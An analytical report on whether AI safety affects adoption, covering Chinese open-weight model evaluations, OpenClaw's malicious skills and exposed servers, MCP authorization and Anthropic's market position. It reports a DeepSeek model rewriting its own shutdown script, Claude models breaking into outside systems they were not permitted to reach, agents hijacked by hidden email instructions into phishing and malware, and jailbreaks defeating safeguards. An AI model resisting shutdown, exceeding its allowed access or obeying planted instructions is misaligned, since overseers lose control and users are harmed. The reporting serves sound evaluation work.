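The best-known safety tests of these models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker tries to make someone else's AI agent follow malicious instructions, for example by hiding them in an email the agent will read. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent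 phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. With it, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests and the US models answered 8%.

CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its findings to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to look for other tests, but bias alone is unlikely to explain differences as large as 94% versus 8%.

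CAISI's 2026 evaluations are also more mixed than propaganda would be. In May, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models, but cheaper than the most comparable one on five of seven benchmarks. It reported no tests of the model's safeguards. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, which was then probably the most capable open-weight model. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused when asked to work as an agent and build software that exploits a security flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

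That same month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Kimi K3 was much less capable than the best US models, but it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts.

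CAISI's setup for the GLM-5.2 comparison partly explains the gap in refusals. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but tested the American ones with the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic run around them. This matches what an attacker would face, because anyone can run GLM-5.2 without filters, but it doesn't show how the models would compare if all or none of them had filters.

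### Tests by others

Other testing agrees with CAISI's finding on agent tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Refusing every such request isn't ideal, though, because a vaccine researcher may need help with some of the same biology.

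Chinese organisations, which have no obvious interest in making Chinese models look bad, have reported problems too. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated nine medium risk and only four lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

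These tests support the view that many Chinese open-weight models have had weaker safeguards than the leading American models, though safeguards vary by model. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article from CNAS, an American think tank that wants tougher policy towards China, calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak", but GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is an exception.

The American tests also provide little information about Qwen, Alibaba's model family, which leads in downloads and derivatives. CAISI's published safeguard results mostly concern DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Nine of the 15 models CAICT tested were Qwen models, but CAICT has anonymised most of its results, so it is hard to compare a model's safety with its popularity. Without scores for the most popular family, nobody can calculate the covariance between alignment and growth in this market.

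### Whether weak safeguards caused the spread

Businesses that use Chinese models give ordinary commercial reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another congressional committee spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt these models, and obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that the main reasons were cost, the freedom to customise and near-frontier performance. The committees regard Chinese models as a threat and had a strong incentive to report that buyers wanted weak safeguards, so their finding is credible.

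Price is a strong explanation for the adoption of these models, but a model that needs more tokens to finish a job can cost more overall despite a lower price per token. Luong reports that in January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, with the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. In CAISI's 2025 tests, however, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek had the cost advantage, although its V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive depending on the benchmark.

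OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a useful comparison because they are American and open-weight, and CAISI included gpt-oss among the US models it tested against DeepSeek in 2025. To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads a certain number of days after release by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. A score above 1 means the model had more downloads than that tenth-ranked model.

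| Model | Developer | Score soon after release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 19.2 at 7 days | 20.3 at 180 days |
| Nemotron Super 120B | Nvidia | 17.0 at 7 days | 11.0 at 60 days |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 5.9 at 7 days | 7.4 at 90 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 1.6 at 7 days | 9.6 at 90 days |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | Below 1 | Below 1 |

The two American models therefore started faster than any of the Chinese ones in the table. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. CAISI found that after a month it had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and under a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Being Chinese, open and capable was not enough to make a model popular. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters, so few people could run it themselves, but R1 was also very large.

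These cases are evidence against the idea that an open-weight model needs weak safeguards to spread, though weak safeguards could still help somewhat. In Kireyev and Vitorino's model of the market, for example, open models could win some users by refusing fewer risky requests. Gpt-oss also looks less successful when measured by research use, since hardly any papers use it alone. That may be because Qwen had a head start and comes in a wide choice of sizes.

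A better test would compare a model with a copy modified to remove its refusals. The two would have nearly the same price, capability and licence, so a difference in downloads would be better evidence of what people think of safeguards. Even then, the people who look for such copies may not resemble the companies that account for most commercial use.

The adoption claim has better support if openness is the trait that adopters reward. Anyone who can modify a model can also remove its safeguards, so favouring open models has the side effect of losing enforceable safeguards. This applies to gpt-oss as much as to DeepSeek's models. CAISI notes that its tests of GLM-5.2 measured only how easily people could misuse the model by prompting it, and that other methods can remove the refusals altogether. The House committees estimate that removing them from Z.ai's newest model takes a few thousand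 dollars' worth of computing.

### What derivative models inherit

How much a derivative inherits from the original model depends on how its maker produced it. Many are compressed copies, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory and behave almost like the original. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new weights for a particular task. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, but developers usually train for a narrow purpose, and much of the model's other behaviour tends to survive.

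The House committees write that a derivative carries the original's training and behaviour into other products without any disclosure of where it came from. This worry is reasonable for flaws that the new developer hasn't looked for. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions about deliveries, for example, has little reason to test whether a hidden instruction can hijack it. But people can deliberately remove the original's safeguards, so a derivative may keep the original's weaknesses and no longer refuse harmful requests.

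A model can also pass on behaviour through text that is used to train another model. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers generated by R1, so it combines Alibaba's weights with some of R1's reasoning patterns. It had nearly 25 million downloads by May 2026.

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that developers cannot always make training on another model's outputs safe by reading the text and deleting anything harmful. They gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers that never mentioned owls. When they trained another copy of the same base model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. Misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different bases, which suggests that the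 numbers carried a pattern that only a closely related model could pick up.

This hidden route requires a shared base model, which limits the danger. R1 and Qwen have different bases, so it probably carried little from one to the other, although the Qwen model could still learn anything visible in R1's answers. But Qwen's popularity makes it more likely that a developer will train one Qwen derivative on the output of another. If both come from the same base model, and not merely the same family, checking the text may not be enough to catch what is passed on. Nobody has shown how often this happens in commercial products.

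### Why nobody can recall a released model

If Alibaba discovered a serious flaw in Qwen3, it could delete the files from Hugging Face and publish a corrected version. Copies that people had already downloaded would still work, and the licence would still allow their owners to share them. A downloaded model has no built-in update system, so Alibaba could not send a fix to those copies. Windows had an update system, and many owners still had not patched their machines when the Slammer and Blaster worms arrived.

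The House committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models should be harder to find than this equipment, because a derivative may have a new name and be part of another company's product, but they may be easier to replace. The committees say replacing a model can take months, but developers on OpenRouter stopped using Llama in about seven months without a programme to pay them.

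Permanence also has advantages. A company that builds a service on a downloaded model can keep using that model even if the developer changes its prices or retires the model, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on the same model, and security teams can run a downloaded model without sending confidential data to anyone.

A developer can't control a model's weights after releasing them, so it has to do its safety checks beforehand. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that treats hosting a model and releasing its weights as separate decisions. ChinaTechNews reports that before any open-weight release, DeepSeek will test the model without its external filters for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. If a model matches the best closed models in any of these areas, DeepSeek will release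 it only if an analysis shows that it is safely below a critical threshold.

The policy addresses the problem that Concordia's test exposed, but it leaves DeepSeek a good deal of discretion. The company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it does not promise to publish its full analysis for the riskiest models. It also assigns a model to the lowest risk level, which requires only the standard procedure, if the model is weaker in a given area than the strongest open model already available. If a rival released an open model that was better at writing cyberattacks, DeepSeek could release one nearly as good under its standard procedure, and neither company could take its model back.

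## OpenClaw and the Model Context Protocol

OpenClaw is free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant able to act on its owner's computer and online accounts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools. Both gained users before they had adequate security. Anderson described a similar pattern in platforms, which attract developers first and add security later. But the developers of OpenClaw and MCP can still fix them after release, which DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot do with weights that people have downloaded.

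### Why OpenClaw spread

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the software in November 2025. *Agents Unleashed* traces its sudden growth to a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January 2026. That week Steinberger renamed it from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw, after Anthropic complained that the original name was too close to Claude.

An owner installs OpenClaw on a laptop or rented server, connects it to a language model, and sends it orders through WhatsApp or another chat app. The agent can then run commands, change files and use the internet on the owner's behalf, according to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026). Add-ons called skills give it new abilities. A skill is mostly a text file of instructions that the agent reads when it needs them. Most users get their skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace.

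The traits that made OpenClaw attractive also made it risky.

| Trait | How it helped OpenClaw spread | The risk it created |
|---|---|---|
| Free, open code | Anyone could try it or improve it | Attackers could study it for weaknesses |
| Easy installation | It ran on an old laptop or a $5 server | People installed it without understanding its settings |
| Broad access | It could answer email or book a restaurant | An intruder could reach everything the agent could |
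| Skills written by others | It gained thousands of new uses within weeks | A skill could contain malicious instructions |

Poor security could spread without anyone wanting it. People wanted an assistant that could do things for them, and an agent needs access to a mailbox to answer email. The risk was a correlated trait that spread along with the access users wanted.

Users also had more warning than the buyers in Anderson's used-car example. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's study for the security company Bitsight, quotes Steinberger's advice that "most non-techies should not install this". The installer displayed warnings too. Some people took precautions, and Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. A separate machine protects the files on the owner's main computer, but not an email account connected to the agent.

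### Malicious skills

In late January 2026, publishing a skill required only one text file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts of the malicious skills. A typical malicious skill looked like a useful tool but included instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency. VirusTotal found that antivirus software could miss such a skill because the skill's file contained almost no code.

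Around the start of February, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 (12%) were malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Other estimates differ widely. *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556 (2%), while Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, cites the security company Bitdefender's estimate of 17%.

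| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, about 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| Bitdefender, early February | Not given | Not given | About 17% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 2% |

The figures vary partly because they were taken on different dates, and the marketplace nearly quadrupled in about two weeks. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell because the number of other skills grew faster. Koi and the Chinese security company Antiy must also have collected or counted skills differently. By 5 February, Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, more than Koi found eleven days later.

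A few prolific publishers also distort the percentages. Antiy attributed 677 skills to one account. Removing that account would have cut Antiy's total by more than half without making the marketplace any harder to attack.

ClawHub then grew too quickly for people to check its skills by hand. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found 33,399 skills in March and 65,175 in June. Of the skills listed in June, 26,229 had been added in March, the busiest month. Checking those at ten minutes each would have taken about 27 people working full time for the month.

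Ordinary users did little of this checking. By June, 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Xiong and Zhang's software found signs of sensitive powers, such as running commands or reaching the internet, in 85% of the skills it could read. That figure overstates the danger, because the software matched patterns in the text, so a web address could be enough to count. Even so, most skills that might have needed checking had no visible sign that anyone had checked them.

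ClawHub added automatic checks instead. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) lists VirusTotal's scanner, one from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and five tests judged by a language model. To find out how well such checks work, Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settle their disagreements. The table compares the results of three scanners with the reviewers' final judgements.

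| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis, which searches for suspicious patterns | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers had concerns about roughly a quarter of the sampled skills that no scanner had flagged. They flagged anything that deserved a closer look, and they drew their sample from just 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March. The result therefore does not mean that a quarter of unflagged skills on ClawHub are malware.

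The same distinction matters for the registry as a whole. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered, or 39%, but nearly all these flags meant "suspicious". VirusTotal labelled only 210 skills malicious, about 0.3%, compared with Koi's earlier figure of 12%. Part of the fall is probably real, since Koi gave ClawHub a list of skills to remove, but VirusTotal's scanner misses too much for this comparison to measure the improvement.

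Outsiders have also lost some ways to check. While Xiong and Zhang were working, the public archive of skill files became inaccessible and ClawHub stopped showing the text of users' comments.

### Exposed installations

By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Many owners wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they changed this setting and put its control page on the public internet. Cruz describes how they saw an error message recommending a safer route, then looked for a way around the error. Early versions could run without a password. The first version called OpenClaw required one, but accepted a single letter.

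According to the US research organisation MITRE (2026), a researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages on 25 January. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 six days later. In February the security company SecurityScorecard published figures of 28,663 (reported by SiliconANGLE, 2026) and 135,000 (cited in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026). Later, less direct reports give higher figures. ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) relays the figure of 245,000 from the security company Cyera, and *ASTELD* (2026) repeats one of over 500,000.

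| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Installations | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Visible at the time, identified by page title |
| 27 January–8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Every distinct one seen in daily scans |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 28,663 | Internet addresses with a control page |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 | The reported peak |
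| 31 March | Censys search by CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Live that day, identified by several technical signs |
| Spring | Cyera | About 245,000 | Publicly accessible servers |
| By August | Reports cited in *ASTELD* | Over 500,000 | Internet-facing, method not stated |

Bitsight's total includes installations that had disappeared by the end of its study, while Censys counted those online at a single point in time. SecurityScorecard counted addresses and updated its dashboard every 15 minutes, so two articles from the same month could give very different numbers. All of these counts left out installations hidden behind a private connection, whether or not they were otherwise safe.

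Censys' count of exposed installations nearly tripled from January to March. Its January search covered only the project's two older names, but it probably missed few installations because the name OpenClaw was only a day old. CyberDesserts concluded that exposure fell by 53% between February and the end of March, but it compared counts from two different companies. The later estimates are too poorly documented to establish a trend, though they don't support a lasting decline.

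Not all exposed installations were open to attack. Censys found that most still required a password or similar token. SecurityScorecard judged 12,812 vulnerable to a complete takeover. Techzine reported that OpenClaw had fixed three serious flaws on 29 January, but most installations visible to researchers were running older versions.

The safe default protected many people. *Agents Unleashed* reports that OpenClaw gained millions of installations within days. Even if there were only a million, the 63,070 exposed in March were about 6% of them. Most owners either kept the default or connected in a more private way.

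### Bans, patches and version 2.0

Within weeks, by 19 February, security fears had led Meta and other AI companies to restrict OpenClaw, according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026). On 11 March, China barred state-run companies and government agencies from installing it on office devices. But CyberDesserts also cites reports that local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on it. At the end of March, about half of the exposed installations were still on Chinese cloud services.

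These bans protected the organisations that imposed them without making OpenClaw safer for anyone else. Volunteers, security companies and eventually OpenAI worked to fix the software. Steinberger joined OpenAI and handed the project to a foundation that OpenAI supports. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort says his company found and fixed 15 flaws in a couple of weeks. *ASTELD* counts over 100 security advisories within five months of OpenClaw's sudden success, including nine in four days in March. The number is high both because the code was poor and because many people were examining it.

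Others built versions meant to contain the agent. NVIDIA's NemoClaw limits which files and network connections it can use. But variants are not necessarily safer than the original. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that 113 of 205 attacks succeeded against one variant, QClaw.

OpenClaw 2.0 appeared at the end of August. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's announcement, credits 933 contributors and emphasises how much easier installation became. Pogorelec's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that setup no longer puts OpenClaw on a network without a password or other authentication, which removes the most obvious way to leave an installation exposed. The new version also lets several people share an agent, though its developers warn that the sharing controls are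 not a security boundary.

OpenClaw's strongest protection is a sandbox, where an agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the computer. The sandbox was off by default, according to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from July. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Register, reports that it stayed off by default in version 2.0, which also stored passwords and other secrets unencrypted.

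This default is hard to change, probably because the sandbox limits what OpenClaw can do. According to the documentation, once an owner turns the sandbox on, it blocks internet access unless the owner allows it, and a skill that needs extra software may not run without further setup. Microsoft faced a similar problem when it turned on the Windows XP firewall by default, but it had far less competition than OpenClaw.

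In September the security company Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: 2 high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's own post, says the developers fixed everything that could be acted on. In one recurring fault, permissions did not carry over correctly when the agent worked in several steps. Another lesson was that an agent must lose access as soon as its owner withdraws it, even mid-task.

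The audit was part of an OpenAI programme for widely used open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that engineers check AI-assisted findings before passing them to a project's developers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week, so flaws are not unique to OpenClaw.

The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging after Cyera found four in April. The developers have also patched those four, but others may remain. A code audit cannot show whether owners have installed the fixes, chosen a good password or added a malicious skill. Leaving the sandbox off is a design decision, so it might not appear in a list of vulnerabilities.

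### Whether users left

OpenClaw's main open-source rival is Hermes Agent, which the AI company Nous Research launched in February. By 10 May, Hermes Agent was processing 224 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, to OpenClaw's 186 billion, according to RoboRhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw's OpenRouter Top Spot* (2026). OpenClaw still led in total use since launch.

Hermes's higher token use is weak evidence that users moved to it from OpenClaw. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* mentions complaints that Hermes uses tokens less efficiently. If Hermes needed 20% more tokens for the same job, the two agents would have been doing about the same amount of work.

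Security does not seem to have been Hermes's main attraction. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* points to its ability to create and improve its own skills. Claw Times notes that Hermes had a missing-authentication flaw and that one release fixed eight top-priority security problems. Claw Times also relays an estimate that roughly 30% of OpenClaw users switched to Hermes. flyingpenguin's *50% Abandon OpenClaw for Hermes* gives a higher figure based on user comments, which are less reliable than a survey.

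Those comments do contain a less obvious reason for leaving. According to flyingpenguin, OpenClaw became less reliable as its developers rushed to close security holes, and users also complained about cost. If so, people were partly reacting to the security fixes. A developer who makes a product safer but less stable may lose customers who would have welcomed the safety alone.

Many people stayed with OpenClaw. ClawHub listed 68,096 skills in July, slightly more than in June, although publishers were adding them much more slowly than in March. Skills can stay listed after people stop using them, so the count shows that the marketplace survived but doesn't measure how busy it was. Nobody seems to have measured how many people left for agents made by the large AI companies. OpenClaw's users and those companies' customers overlap in any case, because OpenClaw runs on the companies' models, and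 version 2.0 looks for an existing ChatGPT or Claude login during setup.

### The Model Context Protocol

Before MCP, developers usually had to write a separate connector between each AI application and each tool. Linking 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 connectors. With a common standard, each application and each tool needs only one, or 110 in all. The tool's connector is a program called an MCP server, which gives the application a list of available actions, such as searching a database, and carries out the model's requests.

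Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google followed in April, although both compete with Anthropic. ChatGPT had far more users than Claude, so Anthropic's interest in compatibility fits Katz and Shapiro's model. OpenAI and Google gained access to tools that developers had already connected to MCP. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, so no single AI company owns it.

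The first version of MCP had no standard rules for deciding who could use a server over the internet. This mattered little for most early servers, which ran on the user's own computer. A revision in March 2025 added authorization rules, four months after the release and at about the time the rival companies joined. The rules were based on OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Another revision that June made it harder for a malicious server to reuse a permission meant for a different server.

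But authorization remained optional. In May 2026, fourteen months after the rules appeared, Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers that required no credentials (Backlist, *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers*, 2026). Some of these servers may be public on purpose, for example to let anyone search a product's manual. Others could let strangers access private data or take actions, and the total does not separate harmless servers from dangerous ones.

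### Old weaknesses in new installations

The count of MCP servers also does not show when their owners set them up. Most are probably recent, because few people ran MCP servers over the internet before March 2025. If so, insecure servers remain mainly because owners kept setting up new ones, rather than because the early ones stayed in use. An owner starting in 2026 could follow the authorization rules from the first day and remain compatible with Claude, ChatGPT and other applications, but many skipped them because a server without a login is quicker to set up.

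OpenClaw's sandbox presents the same choice. Owners can turn it on without persuading anyone else, and they can switch to rival agents. The network effect is weak, except that some skills might stop working. New users seem to leave the sandbox off to avoid its drawbacks more than because they are locked in. This is easier to reverse than lock-in, because turning the sandbox on by default would reach most new users, but waiting for users to demand it has not worked so far.

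OpenClaw's developers, outside security companies and OpenAI have repaired most of the known flaws in its code, and a block on installing it on a network without authentication prevents one dangerous habit. MCP's maintainers have supplied rules that work if people follow them. In both cases, the remaining weakness is that owners have to switch on existing protections themselves.

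## Claude, ChatGPT and whether safety wins customers

OpenClaw's users seem to leave its sandbox off, which suggests that people won't give up much convenience for safety. The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and markets itself on safety. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021, and by October 2026 more American businesses in one large sample were paying Anthropic than were paying OpenAI. This counts against the claim that adoption favours systems that spread well over better-aligned ones only if customers chose Claude for its safety and Claude is better aligned than its rivals.

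### Market shares since 2023

OpenAI had a clear lead at first. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each held the top score on a combined index of tests for about a year. Other companies began to take the lead around April 2024. On the OpenRouter marketplace, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use at some point in 2025.

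*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked competition with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally between two companies scores 5,000. The paper found that the score for language model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, which is like going from about two equal-sized companies to about five.

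More recent figures come from Sensor Tower, which sells app data, and Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. *Will Anthropic Pivot to Consumer?* (Battelle, 2026) and *ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the AI Assistant Market* (Pearl, 2026) report Sensor Tower's figures. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports Ramp's.

| Date | Measure | Result | Who measured it |
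|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | Downloads of iPhone apps | Claude in first place | Sensor Tower |
| 31 May 2026 | Share of the AI assistant market | ChatGPT 46.4%, down from over 50% at the start of the year | Sensor Tower |
| October 2026 | US businesses that paid each company | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | Ramp |

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts any payment made during the month. A single subscription therefore counts as much as a million-dollar contract. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers, so the company with more customers may not have higher sales. Anthropic's lead is also small. In August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported from Ramp's data that OpenAI was catching up, but in October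 Anthropic gained 1.1 percentage points while OpenAI stayed level.

Some of these researchers have a stake in the subject. Kharazian works for Ramp, which uses the index to promote its data. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* has four authors. Two worked at Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, and a third worked at Amazon, which has invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

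In early 2026 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove some of its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused because it feared mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. By 3 March Claude was the most downloaded iPhone app. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

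The dispute is the closest thing to a natural experiment on Anthropic's reputation, because it changed the company's public image much faster than its products or prices usually change. But it also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity, and some people may have installed Claude to protest against the government. A download ranking doesn't show how many new users were still using Claude a month later, or whether they had stopped using ChatGPT. ChatGPT's market share fell over the following months, but Claude was one of several assistants competing with it.

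The dispute was also about how Anthropic would let an army use Claude, so someone who admired the company's refusal learned nothing from it about whether Claude gives honest answers.

The same refusal lost Anthropic a large customer. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon stopped using Claude and expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. An appeals court had refused in September to suspend the supply-chain designation. Anthropic's limits attracted some customers and drove away another, and nobody has published figures showing which effect was larger.

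### Capability, coding and price

Capability and coding tools explain Anthropic's growth among businesses at least as well as safety does. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026, too late to explain the October figures. But businesses pay for the strongest models, and Kharazian found that four top model lines from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in October.

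Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter use models close to the best available, while people who want translation or role-play often choose much weaker ones. A company with strong coding models would therefore do well among Ramp's customers even if those customers didn't care about safety.

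Price is a weaker explanation. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price, while open-weight models with similar test scores cost about 90% less. In 2025 those cheaper models had less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens, although Chinese models alone have since reached about half. Businesses that paid more for Claude must have valued something that the tests did not measure. This could have been safety, or it could have been speed, reliability or the tools built around the model.

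SpaceXAI's growth suggests that a company can win business customers without a reputation for safety. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, the largest gain of the three companies. Kharazian credits SpaceXAI's coding product, popular consumer agent and computing power, and compares its path to Anthropic's.

Bad news about safety did not visibly hurt Anthropic either. In July and September the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and in September members of its staff resigned over safety. Its share of Ramp's businesses still rose the next month. This does not settle whether customers care about safety, because OpenAI also had serious incidents and Anthropic may still have looked safer.

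*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed safety steps that he said had been very costly to the company, including strong biological safeguards and support for a California AI safety law. If safety reliably won customers, these steps should have cost less than he suggests. But he was answering a critic and had a reason to stress the cost, because an expensive sacrifice would be more convincing.

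No published survey or experiment seems to have isolated the effect of safety on sales. A good study would ask business buyers to choose between models with the same price and test scores but different safety records. It would also need to specify the kind of safety, because a bank worried about leaked data and a voter worried about autonomous weapons may both call Claude safer.

### Reputation and measured alignment

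A buyer who wants the best-aligned model has little evidence of which one that is. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but a good score may only mean that training taught the model to pass the test.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* on its own models. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

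METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

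This reason for low risk doesn't give customers a reason to choose Claude, because it applies to any rival's model with the same abilities. METR also did not compare Claude with ChatGPT, so its review can't show whether customers who moved to Anthropic got a better-aligned product.

The October review was light, relying entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. In November METR published a review of a different section, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research, with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

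Openness about safety incidents can work against a company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In each, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the cases. It then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. A buyer who simply counted reported incidents would have thought Anthropic less safe than a company that never searched.

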